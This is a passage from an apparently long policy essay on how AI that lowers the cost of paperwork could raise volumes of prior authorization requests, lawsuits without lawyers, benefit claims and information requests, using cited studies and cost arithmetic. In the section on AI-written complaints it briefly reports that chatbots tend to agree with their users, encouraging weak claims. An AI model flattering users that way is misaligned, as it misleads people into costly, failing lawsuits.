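| 1,000 cycles with AI | $36,000 | $5,000 | $41,000 |
| 1,250 cycles with AI | $45,000 | $6,250 | $51,250 |
| 1,707 cycles with AI | $61,500 | $8,500 | $70,000 |
| 2,000 cycles with AI | $72,000 | $10,000 | $82,000 |

A 71 percent rise in the number of prior authorization cycles would cancel the saving (a rebound of 100 percent), not counting the cost of the tools. If the tools cost the two sides a combined $10 per cycle, a 37 percent rise would cancel it.

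The insurer starts to lose money once cycles rise by more than 25 percent, but the provider still benefits financially until they have risen fivefold, so it has little reason to limit them.

If doctors appealed every Medicare Advantage denial once, the number of cycles would grow by only about 7 percent, far short of a 71 percent rise. Appeals cost more than ordinary requests when doctors have to argue them in person, but the gap would still be large. To cancel the saving, either requests would have to go back and forth several more times, as in the "bot wars", or insurers would have to require authorization for much more care.

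### What the hurdle does to spending

Unlike most paperwork, prior authorization is something insurers want to discourage some of the treatment people ask for. Insurers can refuse a request, but the effort of making one also leads some doctors and patients to give up. If AI removes that effort, spending on treatment can rise by more than AI saves on paperwork.

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect using Medicare drug plans from 2007 to 2015. Medicare assigns many low-income members to a drug plan at random if they do not choose one. One plan may require authorization for a drug that another covers without it, so similar patients face different rules by chance. Because these patients pay almost nothing for their drugs, differences in price cannot explain differences in use.

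Requiring authorization for a drug reduced the share of patients who took it by 26.9 percent. About half of the deterred patients took a related drug instead, and the other half took no drug of that type. Some of them may have given up at the pharmacy without asking their doctor to complete the form. In an industry survey that Brot and colleagues cite, 83 percent of authorization requests began only after a patient had tried to fill the prescription and run into the requirement.

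Brot and colleagues estimate that the requirements reduced drug spending by $96 per member per year and cost about $10 in paperwork. Abolishing them would therefore save the $10 but add $96 to drug spending. When the first version of the study appeared, Zarek Brot, then publishing as Brot-Goldberg, said that "bureaucracy may be there for a reason," as quoted in UChicago Harris' *New Study Finds Medicare's Prior Authorization Bureaucracy Produces Program Savings* (2023).

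The paperwork figure looks low. It is based on a cost of $22.48 per request, of which the insurer bears only $3.95, while the Peterson institute's midpoint for insurers is $45. Drug requests may be simpler than requests for surgery or scans, which could explain part of the difference. But even at $70 per request, the paperwork would cost only about $30 per member, and it would cancel the drug savings only if the average request took more than three cycles.

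How much of the $96 saving would remain after automation depends on why prior authorization reduces spending. If it works because insurers learn which patients don't qualify, they can keep most of the saving while software fills in the forms. If it works mainly because people give up, AI will remove much of the saving. Brot and colleagues cite research on physical therapy that found the benefits of such screening came largely from the monitoring rather than the burden.

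AI could also make the monitoring less informative. If a doctor spends half an hour on a form, the insurer can infer that the patient probably needs the drug. Most of that evidence is lost when software completes the form in seconds. Participants in the Peterson workshop worried that AI-written justifications would raise approval rates and medical spending.

Higher spending might be worth it. Brot and colleagues estimated how much patients valued the forgone drugs from how they responded when the price of their drugs fell. The estimate was $56 per member per year if prior authorization deters the patients who value the drugs least, and $207 if it deters patients at random. The net financial saving of $86 falls between the two, so on these figures the requirements could leave people better or worse off overall. The data on patients' health were too imprecise to settle the question. Prior authorization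 reduced use somewhat less for types of drugs with large known benefits, which is reassuring, but it reduced use more among older and non-white patients.

Much of the $96 saving is also a transfer. Medicare usually pays far more for a brand-name drug than the drug costs to make, so when fewer patients take it, part of the saving comes out of the manufacturer's profit. The paperwork, by contrast, uses up people's working time.

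### Cheaper reviews could mean more reviews

The cost of reviewing requests affects which treatments insurers require authorization for. Suppose 100 patients would take a drug and an authorization requirement deters 27 of them. The insurer spends $3,285 reviewing requests for the other 73, at $45 each. The requirement is worthwhile only if it saves the insurer more than about $122 per deterred patient. If AI cuts the cost of a review to $36, the threshold falls to about $97, and it becomes worthwhile to require authorization for cheaper drugs.

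AI on the doctor's side has the opposite effect. If easier forms mean only 10 patients give up, the insurer has to review 90 requests to deter those 10. Even at $36 a review, it would have to save $324 per deterred patient to cover the cost of the reviews. Insurers might respond by dropping requirements, or by refusing more requests to make up for fewer patients giving up. Either way, they have little reason to consider doctors' time, because they don't pay for it.

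Brot and colleagues found that insurers mostly required prior authorization for expensive drugs with few users, where it saves the most per form. When they simulated extending the requirement to all other drugs, the paperwork cost more than the reduction in drug spending. Cheaper reviews would give insurers less reason to limit which drugs need authorization.

Mello and colleagues worry that cheap reviews could "supercharge a flawed process" and make care easier to deny or delay. A tool trained on an insurer's past decisions may repeat the insurer's mistakes. Tools that predict which appeals will succeed will discourage doctors from appealing denials that an insurer almost never reverses, which rewards the insurer for refusing to reverse them. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 61 percent of doctors were concerned that AI was raising denial rates or would do so.

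Human review may be a weak safeguard if the reviewer sees only what the software has selected. Mello and colleagues would limit insurers' AI to straightforward approvals. A medical professional would assess the harder requests without an AI summary, even though this saves less time. Their proposal would protect patients but leave the most expensive part of the insurer's work largely unautomated.

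The federal government is now testing AI reviews in traditional Medicare, which has required prior authorization for very few services. Its WISeR trial began in January 2026 in six states and covers treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as certain skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients describe the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Early complaints are a poor guide to the final result, and they don't show whether the trial is saving money. An earlier Medicare prior authorization requirement for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved about $650 million over four years, according to KFF.

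If WISeR succeeds, it could spread. Bair, in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, expects similar systems to reach private insurers, state programmes and more of Medicare, because software is easier to expand than a staff of clinicians. Each new authorization requirement adds requests. Authorization reviews in traditional Medicare had already nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024, to 628,000, while the government added services that require authorization.

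### Deciding during the visit

The most promising use of AI is to settle the request while the patient is still with the doctor. In the physical therapy example, the system would show the doctor that the insurer can approve 12 sessions immediately and what evidence the insurer would need to approve 18. The doctor could then accept 12 or add the evidence, without a denial or a second submission. Optum, a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, is building such a system, and the insurer Highmark is developing another with Abridge, which makes AI scribes.

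The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that appeals fell by 88 percent and denials caused by missing information fell by 68 percent in a Cleveland Clinic pilot of an Optum drug authorization system. These figures are self-reported and do not include the cost of the system. The institute considers the existing projects too narrow to expand yet, partly because insurers' medical policies differ so much.

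Chen, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) report a more detailed study in *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience*. Three cancer radiotherapy centres in a New York health system adopted software that gathers the required documents and warns staff if a request doesn't match the insurer's policy. Initial denial rates averaged 7.6 percent in comparison cases and 2.6 percent in cases that used the software. The median wait fell from 4.2 to 2.8 working days. The mix of treatments doctors prescribed did not change significantly, which is some evidence that easier requests do not lead to more expensive care.

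The software used fixed rules rather than AI, and one of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. The comparison relied mainly on earlier cases, so other changes could have contributed. The study did not measure total costs. If each avoided denial saved one $70 cycle, five fewer denials per 100 requests would save $3.50 per request. Any larger saving would have to come mostly from reducing the staff time needed to prepare each request. Radiotherapy may be unusual, since a cancer patient is less likely than a patient with a sore shoulder to ask for treatment just because the form is easy.

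Rediger (2026) argues in *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* that insurers and providers could prevent disputes instead of automating them if they used AI to share information and check requests against the same rules. Rediger accepts that this depends on paying both sides in a way that rewards lower total costs. Even with shared rules, insurers and providers would disagree about patients whose need for treatment is a matter of judgement.

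### Common interfaces and fewer requirements

A 2024 federal rule should make it easier to get authorization decisions during a patient's visit. By January 1, 2027, Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid programmes and certain other insurers must offer a standard software interface for prior authorization. A clinic's record system will be able to check with the insurer's system whether a treatment needs authorization and which documents to send, and then receive the decision. Since 2026 the rule has also required insurers to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days, and to give a reason for each denial. The AMA's *We must fix prior authorization* cites a government estimate that the technology will save medical practices $15 billion over ten years.

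Many insurers will probably miss the deadline for electronic prior authorization. *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reports a survey in which only one in ten insurers was completely ready. *Where do healthcare leaders stand with APIs* (Becker's) reports another in which a quarter of insurers expected to spend more than $5 million on the interfaces (APIs). Few providers responded to that survey, and only a quarter of those that did thought they were likely to be ready in time.

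The rule also excludes drugs, which made up more than half of authorization requests in a 2017 survey. CMS's *Electronic Prior Authorization* describes an April 2026 proposal to include them from October 2027. Like the HIPAA message formats, the interface leaves insurers' criteria in place, so one insurer may approve the request for 18 sessions while another offers 12.

In June 2025, dozens of insurers voluntarily pledged to require authorization for fewer services, among other changes. By 2027, they aim to answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests in real time. *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that, according to their trade group, they have since eliminated 6.5 million authorizations, or 11 percent. But some insurers now say they will not carry out every part of the pledge, and patients and doctors report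 little improvement. Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers have made similar promises for the health plans they fund themselves, according to *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* (LaPointe, 2026).

Dropping a requirement saves the full $70 cost of each authorization, while automating it saves $29 under the assumptions above. At $70 each, the 6.5 million eliminated authorizations would have cost about $455 million, as much as insurers and providers would save by automating nearly 16 million. The actual saving may be smaller if the eliminated authorizations were mostly simple ones. Additional exchanges between insurers and providers can't erode the paperwork saving, because there are no requests left to process. Insurers do have to pay for any care the requirement would have prevented, so they lose least by dropping it for treatments that they almost always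 approve and that doctors would rarely order without good reason.

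## Lawsuits: what happens when filing becomes cheap

An insurer can stop requiring authorization for a treatment if the requests cost too much to review, but a court has to deal with every lawsuit filed. American state courts faced the consequences well before generative AI, when debt collectors began to sue in very large numbers.

### Debt collection suits

Debt buyers are companies that buy unpaid bills from banks, hospitals and other creditors, sometimes for less than a cent on the dollar, and try to collect the full amount. If the debtor doesn't pay, the debt buyer can sue. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020), debt collection suits rose from fewer than 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. That increase of 2.3 million equals the increase in all state civil cases over the same period.

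Curl and colleagues attribute the rise in debt lawsuits to technology that helped collectors buy up debts and sue over them cheaply. Pew Charitable Trusts points to rising household debt and to the growth of debt buying, from $6 billion of debt in 1993 to $98 billion in 2013. The two explanations are compatible, because suing over small debts is worthwhile only if there are unpaid debts to collect and suing is cheap. But nobody seems to have measured how many of the suits automated filing produced. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, notes that cost still deters professional debt buyers from suing for less than $500, and often for less than $1,000. By lowering that cost, AI could bring many of those smaller debts to court.

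More than 70 percent of debt suits end in a default judgment. The defendant doesn't respond, so the court rules for the collector without examining the facts. Some defendants never learn of the suit, because in many places the collector only has to mail the papers to the defendant's last known address. Others don't recognise the name of the company that bought their debt. Fewer than 10 percent have a lawyer. In Maryland, courts ordered the average defendant to pay $2,811 of debt plus $512 in interest, court costs and the collector's legal fees.

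Courts coped partly by doing less work on each case. Curl and colleagues report that some delegated cases to court assistants, while others ran "judgeless courtrooms" with loose standards of evidence. Court spending therefore understates the cost of the additional suits, because it excludes what people lost when courts wrongly ruled against them.

AI could also help defendants respond. In Utah, 53 percent of debt defendants with lawyers won, compared with 19 percent of those without, although lawyers may have taken the stronger cases. New York defendants can answer by ticking boxes on a form, but one box is for "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. A chatbot can explain the word in seconds. If half of the defendants who now default responded, courts would have about 1.4 million more contested cases a year, based on the 2013 figures. That would be fairer but more expensive,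 at least until collectors stopped bringing suits they expected to lose.

Several states have put some of the cost back on the collectors. Since 2009, North Carolina has barred courts from entering a default judgment unless the collector supplies records of the original debt, and by 2018 eleven states required such documents.

### The rise in federal suits without lawyers

Suing without a lawyer is much harder in federal court than in state court. The filing fee is $405, about twice the typical state fee, and the complaint (the document that starts a suit) must include enough facts to make the claim plausible. For two decades, people representing themselves, called "pro se" litigants, accounted for about 11 percent of federal civil cases.

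Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding suits by prisoners and organised mass litigation. They matched the cases to 46 million entries from court dockets, which list everything that happens in a case, such as motions, responses, orders and hearings. They also ran an AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026.

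| | Self-represented cases per year | Share of civil cases | Sampled complaints with AI-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 23,210 | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | | | 18.0% |

(Cases are by fiscal year and complaints by calendar year. "Before AI" means 2005–2022 for cases and 2019–2022 for complaints.)

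Nearly all the growth came from people who chose to sue. The number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. Cases with lawyers on both sides did not decline, so there is little sign that plaintiffs replaced their lawyers with AI, though some may have done so if other plaintiffs with lawyers took their place.

The growth also depended on the type of case. Shah and Levy sorted 86 case types by how often people represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in the half where self-representation was already common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and consumer credit. It barely moved in the other half, which includes patents, securities fraud, product liability and insurance. A chatbot can help anyone write a civil rights complaint, which is largely a well-organised account of what happened,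 but a patent case takes months of expert evidence and argument after the complaint.

Each case also generates more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case produced 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Since there were also more cases, the average court received 158 percent more early docket entries from self-represented cases than before. Most of this increase came in 2025. Entries also rose by 23 percent in cases where both sides had lawyers, as the contest model predicts when both sides can write with less effort.

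### Unfinished cases and the missing comparison group

Recent lawsuits are hard to compare with old ones because many are still open. Suppose half of all cases take 6 months and the other half take 18. Cases filed long ago have all finished, and their average length is a year. Among cases filed 8 months ago, only the short ones have finished, so the average for finished cases is 6 months, even though lawsuits take as long as they did before.

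Shah and Levy avoid this error by following every case for the same length of time. They drop cases filed less than 180 days before their data end, then calculate what share of the rest finished within 180 days. By this measure, self-represented cases end no faster or slower than before the pandemic. But the method doesn't show how cases that take longer than 180 days turn out, and the new cases that survive longest may be the strongest.

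Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the rise. Everyone with an internet connection gained access to the same chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without AI to compare with. Their argument is based on timing. The share of self-represented cases was stable for 17 years, including during the 2008 recession, and began to climb as AI spread. A local cause is also unlikely, since all but six states had more of these cases in 2025 than in their busiest year before AI.

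The detector provides more direct but still incomplete evidence. It flagged only 1 of 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms are rare. However, the archive that supplied the complaints overrepresents those filed by lawyers. The 18 percent figure therefore shows that AI-written complaints are reaching the courts, but not how many of the additional plaintiffs used AI or would not have sued without it.

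The connection is easier to see in Vermont. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in 2024. Nearly all of them were filed by people asking a judge to make the immigration agency decide their delayed applications. They shared instructions online, and one guide recommended drafting the papers with Microsoft's Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to polish them. But Vermont is a small part of the national rise. Without it, the national self-represented share would be less than half a percentage point lower.

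### What happens to AI-written complaints

*The New Pro Se*, a University of Miami study by Cohen-Sasson, uses the same federal case records, so its similar figures for the rise in filings are not independent confirmation. It also examines the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two areas where filings grew fast, civil rights and a mixed category of claims under other federal statutes. The study flags a complaint as probably AI-written if its sentences are unusually even in length, its vocabulary is varied, and it uses many words common in chatbot text. Some people wrote like this before chatbots, so the study subtracts the rate at which earlier complaints were flagged. The remaining increase equals 13.9 percent of the complaints that were not made on a court's standard form.

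| Freely written complaints since late 2022 | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints look more professional but fare worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests chatbots are better at producing citations than at building a plausible claim from the plaintiff's facts. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which could encourage people to file weak claims. The difference in wins is weak evidence because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment.

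Part of the gap in dismissals may also come from timing. The outcome figures cover only finished cases, and AI-written complaints became more common over time, so the flagged cases were probably filed later on average. More of them would still have been open when the study ended, and the finished ones would tend to be those that judges dismissed quickly. Shah and Levy's 180-day method guards against this bias and shows only a small change across all self-represented cases. Dismissals rose from about 60 to 63 percent of finished cases and settlements from 20 to 23 percent, while outright wins stayed below 1 percent.

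The two studies also conflict over case types. Shah and Levy list immigration and benefit appeals among the areas with the largest increases in their conclusion, but in the Miami figures the self-represented share fell in both immigration and Social Security cases. That share can fall while the number of self-represented cases rises, if lawyers' filings grow faster. But Shah and Levy's own analysis places Social Security appeals and most immigration cases in the group that barely changed, so the Miami account seems more reliable on this point.

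### What the additional suits are worth

When filings rise and the success rate stays the same, more people succeed. In Shah and Levy's data, self-represented cases that settled within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500 over the same span, or between two and three additional dismissals for each additional settlement. Some defendants may also have settled weak claims just to avoid legal fees.

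The people gaining access are not mainly the poorest. Courts waive the filing fee for plaintiffs who swear they cannot afford it, and Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. But the total number of self-represented plaintiffs grew so much that about 30 percent more people sued with a waiver than before. Cohen-Sasson also argues, reasonably, that having a complaint heard can be valuable even to someone who loses, though plaintiffs get only a limited hearing if their cases end before the defendant answers.

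Some lawsuits help the person who files but harm others. An immigration applicant in Vermont who wins a court order may get a decision months sooner. If the agency has no more staff than before, other applicants have to wait longer, which gives them a reason to sue as well.

The number of self-represented cases in 2025 was 79 percent higher than the average before AI. If AI cut the cost of preparing a suit by more than 44 percent, self-represented plaintiffs as a group would have spent less than before. The costs of courts and defendants may have risen in line with docket entries, by 158 percent. In that case, even if AI had made suing free for plaintiffs, the total cost would have fallen only if they used to spend more than 1.58 times as much on each suit as the court and defendant combined. That is possible, because learning federal procedure can take an ordinary person weeks. But the defendant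 has a lawyer in nearly all of these suits, so the total cost has probably risen, assuming that AI caused most of the increase in cases.

### Why judges are the fixed resource

A busy law firm can hire more lawyers, but a court "cannot hire 40 new judges by Friday," as Daily Journal's *A flood at the courthouse door* puts it. Only Congress can add federal judgeships, which it last did on a large scale in 1990, and the Senate must approve new judges.

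Self-represented plaintiffs take up a disproportionate share of judges' time. Judges must read their papers charitably, looking for a valid claim behind technical mistakes. They also have to deal with precedents that chatbots invent. Campbell Law Observer's *AI's Threat to Judicial Economy*, an opinion piece, reports that federal courts punished improper use of AI 13 times in 2024, and that the count had reached 147 by September 2025. Self-represented litigants committed more than half of the violations.

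Federal civil filings of all kinds were 14.4 percent higher in 2025 than the average before AI. If judges worked the same total hours, each case would get 12.6 percent less time. Cases have not taken longer so far, so judges and their staff must be working more, working faster or giving each case less attention. The last of these has happened before. Arbel cites research by Bert Huang showing that a surge of cases from government agencies can lead appeal courts to examine ordinary civil appeals less closely, a loss that does not appear in any court's budget.

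Lawsuits do not move faster just because lawyers work faster, since judges' time is limited. In Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026), lawyers say that AI gets them to a first draft sooner but that they spend longer checking it. Most see no change in how quickly cases move.

### How much litigation could grow

Arbel calls a doubling of litigation "not implausible" and uses a two- to fivefold range to show how much money courts would need if there were room for that much growth. Arbel also expects that most of the potential suits will never be filed. Curl and colleagues overstate this when they describe Arbel as predicting a two- to fivefold increase.

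The number of lawsuits could certainly grow a lot. Arbel cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year, while state courts received about 17 million civil cases in 2013. Litigation would double if about one in seven of those problems became a lawsuit. A fivefold increase would require more than half of them to become lawsuits, which is hard to reconcile with Arbel's expectation that most will stay out of court. Many of the problems are also small. One of Arbel's examples is a housekeeper whose employers promised $600 a week and paid $300.

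Litigation could also grow less than the number of people able to sue. If employers and landlords expect more lawsuits, some will obey the law more carefully or settle before anyone files. Federal cases rose 14.4 percent, far short of doubling, but Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, which handle more than 90 percent of cases under simpler rules. Arbel wrote in 2025 that the claim should be considered disproved if AI has had no meaningful effect on litigation within five to eight years. The federal figures already make such a lack of effect unlikely.

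### Fees, screening, more judges and AI

Raising court fees would almost certainly reduce filings, and the fee itself is only a transfer. But fees deter valid small claims along with weak ones. A $405 fee deters someone with a 1 percent chance of winning $20,000, whose claim is worth $200 on average, but also someone certain to recover $300 in unpaid wages. Waivers protect the poorest plaintiffs, but not those who earn slightly too much to qualify.

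Courts can also demand more from a complaint. Two Supreme Court decisions, in 2007 and 2009, required federal claims to be plausible, partly because discovery is expensive. Arbel compares this requirement to a test of commitment. As with prior authorization forms, AI removes most of the effort that made the test informative, and it can invent convincing details. In the Miami figures, judges dismissed the polished complaints at least as often as the others, which suggests that they still recognise weak claims. But a judge or clerk has to read a complaint before rejecting it, so the screening no longer saves the court as much time. Raising the standard further would mainly hurt people without lawyers, as the two decisions did.

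Page limits are more promising because they protect the judge's time. Arbel doubts that they can withstand AI, since chatbots are good at shortening text, but a 20-page brief takes no longer to read if a chatbot cut it down from 60 pages. A complicated case may not fit within the limit, however. Banning AI-written filings would be harder to defend. Even if detectors are now accurate enough to enforce a ban, it would take AI away from people who can't afford a lawyer.

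More judges would relieve the shortage directly, but doubling the federal courts' budget would cost another $9.4 billion a year. Curl and colleagues mention ways to raise the money, such as taxing legal services or investors who finance lawsuits. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main federal judges, or to a new lower court that relies mostly on AI. Either option would cost less, but people without lawyers could receive a lower standard of justice, as happened in the debt courts.

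Arbel's preferred response is to give the courts AI as well. Software could summarise each filing and answer questions about it, such as whether the plaintiff mentions a deadline for suing. Unlike the other proposals, this would make each case cheaper to handle without turning anyone away. The judge would still have to check any fact that matters, because the software can make things up. Current guidance also forbids federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. The legal scholar Richard Re, whom Arbel cites, warns that judges who stop writing their own opinions may also reason less carefully.

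Brazil may be the best place to see how far AI can help courts. Chambers' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts* reports that each Brazilian judge receives 8.4 times as many new cases as a European judge, and that companies now automate their responses to automated consumer claims. Curl and colleagues cite an early report that AI is helping Brazil's courts resolve cases faster. But long waits discourage people from suing, so faster courts may attract more cases.

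## Benefit claims, complaints and information requests to public offices

Like courts, many public offices have to answer whatever people send them. Benefit offices, planning departments and ombudsmen (independent bodies that investigate complaints) often charge nothing, so the main limit on their workload has been the effort it takes to apply or complain.

### What keeps people from applying

*Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the trouble of claiming a benefit into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, whether you qualify and how to apply. Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, collecting documents and meeting deadlines. Psychological costs are the stress and stigma of dealing with a public office.

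Suppose a warehouse worker becomes too ill to work. A chatbot can tell her which benefits fit her circumstances and explain the rules in plain language, which removes most of the effort of learning about them. It can also draft her application. An AI agent, meaning software that can carry out tasks as well as write, can attach her medical letters, keep track of deadlines and follow up with the office if it doesn't reply. She has fewer stressful calls to make, though she must still attend any medical examination in person and may still feel ashamed of claiming.

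These burdens fall more heavily on some people than others. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction*, describe them as both a source and a consequence of inequality. *Administrative Burden* argues that the level of burden often reflects a deliberate political choice. A government can promise a benefit to everyone who qualifies but limit spending by making it hard to claim.

### When more people claim what they are owed

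Many people never claim what the law entitles them to, so a rise in claims can mean that the law is starting to work as written. The added payments are transfers from taxpayers to claimants. But some offices rely on some people not claiming. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) notes that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, the share of entitled people who claim.

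Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people are entitled to £1,000 a year and 60,000 of them claim it. Each claim takes £60 worth of the claimant's time and £50 worth of the office's. AI then cuts the claimant's cost to £20, and another 20,000 entitled people apply.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Claimants' time | £3.6 million | £1.6 million |
| Office's processing | £3.0 million | £4.0 million |
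| Total cost | £6.6 million | £5.6 million |
| Benefits paid (transfer) | £60 million | £80 million |

The total cost falls by £1 million, but the government's spending rises from £63 million to £84 million. Nearly all of the increase is money it had already promised. If the government could not afford this, it could hold payments at £60 million by cutting the benefit to £750, which would fund the new claimants by giving the original ones less.

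If none of the 20,000 new claimants qualify and the office rejects them all, their claims use up £1.4 million of time and help nobody, yet the government spends only £1 million more than before. Growth in invalid claims adds much less to government spending than growth in valid ones, so a budget overrun is a poor sign of waste.

Unlike benefit claims, information requests involve no payment to the person who asks, so their entire cost is the resources used to handle them. The Parliament of Australia reports that public servants spent more than a million hours and A$86.2 million on 34,706 requests in 2023–24, or about 29 hours and A$2,500 per request.

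### Agentic flooding

Agentic flooding, as Schmitz and colleagues define it, occurs when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. Their definition of agents includes ordinary chatbots that can use tools such as web search.

AI is expected to flood public offices with requests, mainly because it makes them easier to make. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, long before chatbots, reports rose by 33 percent. AI can also make a request more likely to succeed. Companies that take a share of successful claims have a reason to send more of them, and hostile groups may want to overwhelm an office.

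To find out whether flooding is already happening, Schmitz and colleagues used a language model to search for affected services in 12 countries, then checked the results themselves. They kept 84 of 2,288 candidates. Each had a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable source who attributed the change to AI. Requests had become more complex in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. In nearly all the cases, people used chatbots to write text and did the rest by hand.

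Schmitz and colleagues say their cases do not prove that AI caused the surges. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. They argue that any other explanation would require many separate officials to be wrong. But they chose cases in which somebody had blamed AI, which weakens this argument. Among more than 2,000 services, some officials will blame AI for growth that has other causes, and an office with a backlog has an obvious reason to do so.

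In one of the 84 cases, Australian ministers blamed AI bots for a flood of information requests when they proposed a bill to tighten the rules in 2025. According to The Nightly's *Labor’s blame of ‘AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs’ for FOI attack*, departments could not give a Senate inquiry any evidence of this and admitted that they did not collect such data. Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) shows that the bill left the Senate's agenda in March 2026.

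Schmitz and colleagues also predict that the most exposed services are those where a successful request is worth a lot of money and complicated procedures used to keep people away, such as court claims and tax returns. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, fit this description. They largely attribute a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. But the prediction rests mostly on theory and earlier surges, and nobody has tested it. Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain moderate so far and do not expect services to collapse, since governments can quickly bring back fees and other obstacles. They worry more that governments will do so, because such obstacles deter poorer people most.

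### Information requests and planning objections

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body for its records. Requests to UK government departments rose by 21 percent in 2025, from 38,536 to 46,545, and Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, thinks AI is probably one cause. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *New measure aims to protect FOI rights from danger of 'AI overload'* (2026) cites polling suggesting that AI tools prompted about one in eight recent requests under the UK law. One eighth of the 2025 total is about 5,800 requests, which is less than the increase of about 8,000, so even if nobody would have made them without AI, something else contributed too. The comparison is rough because the poll was not limited to requests to departments.

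The growth has also slowed. In the first quarter of 2026, departments received only 2 percent more requests than a year earlier, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), although AI use presumably kept spreading. Requests to all central government bodies fell by 10 percent, but this is weak evidence about AI's effect because the drop at the National Archives was larger than the total drop. The transfer of millions of military service records had earlier caused a surge in requests there.

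There is better evidence that AI makes requests longer. For *The impact of AI on UK FOI requests*, the blogger foimonkey ran a purpose-built detector on more than a million requests from the website WhatDoTheyKnow. It classed 99.9 percent of the requests from before ChatGPT as human-written, so false alarms are rare. Requests flagged as AI-written averaged 249 words, compared with 135 for requests from before ChatGPT. The extra words take only a minute to read, but the share of requests that ask for five years of data has more than doubled. In foimonkey's experience, people writing for themselves usually ask for one to three years. Chatbots' tendency to ask for five could add hours of searching for data that the requester did not particularly want.

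Appeals to the Scottish Information Commissioner, who reviews refused information requests, rose from 593 to 1,084 in a year. Two applicants sent 120 of them within two months, and the commissioner found evidence that AI had generated these entirely. Those 120 appeals account for about a quarter of the increase, and AI use is only suspected in the rest.

Residents can object to planning applications. Peters, in *Drowning in AI tide*, reports a confirmed AI-driven campaign that produced at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a Midlands resident who sent more than 500 emails, apparently AI-written, about one housing application. The emails included an error-filled 160-page report on a 35-page transport statement. These cases show how much work one campaign or person can now create, but not whether objections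 have risen across the country.

### Complaints and claims-management companies

Mass claims are older than generative AI. Claims-management companies pursue compensation for their clients in return for a share of it, and many have long sent the same template over and over. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, remains free for consumers. In April 2025 it began to charge professional representatives, such as these companies and law firms, £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. Under the rules for the first year, they got £175 back if the complaint succeeded. Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives* gives the results, leaving out disputes over car finance:

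| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from professional representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| Share upheld | 25% | 37% |
| Share abandoned | 19% | 1% |
| Cases brought directly by consumers | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Share upheld | 35% | 30% |

(The 2025–26 figures for upheld cases cover the first nine months.)

The fee cut a lot of waste, because representatives abandoned or withdrew almost 27,000 fewer cases. Those extra cases could have cost financial firms more than £17 million in case fees without helping any customer.

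By a crude estimate from the service's figures, successful complaints fell by roughly 20,000 a year, which leaves room to doubt its conclusion that the evidence does not point to reduced access to justice because more people now complain directly. If the upheld shares applied to every case, successful complaints through representatives fell from about 21,000 to 2,600, and successful direct complaints fell from about 55,000 to 53,000. The estimate is crude because more than a quarter of the later cases were still open and the upheld shares may leave out abandoned cases. Some complaints may also have ended for reasons unrelated to the fee. But representatives told the service that they were dropping low-value cases, so the fee probably deterred some valid complaints along with the bad ones.

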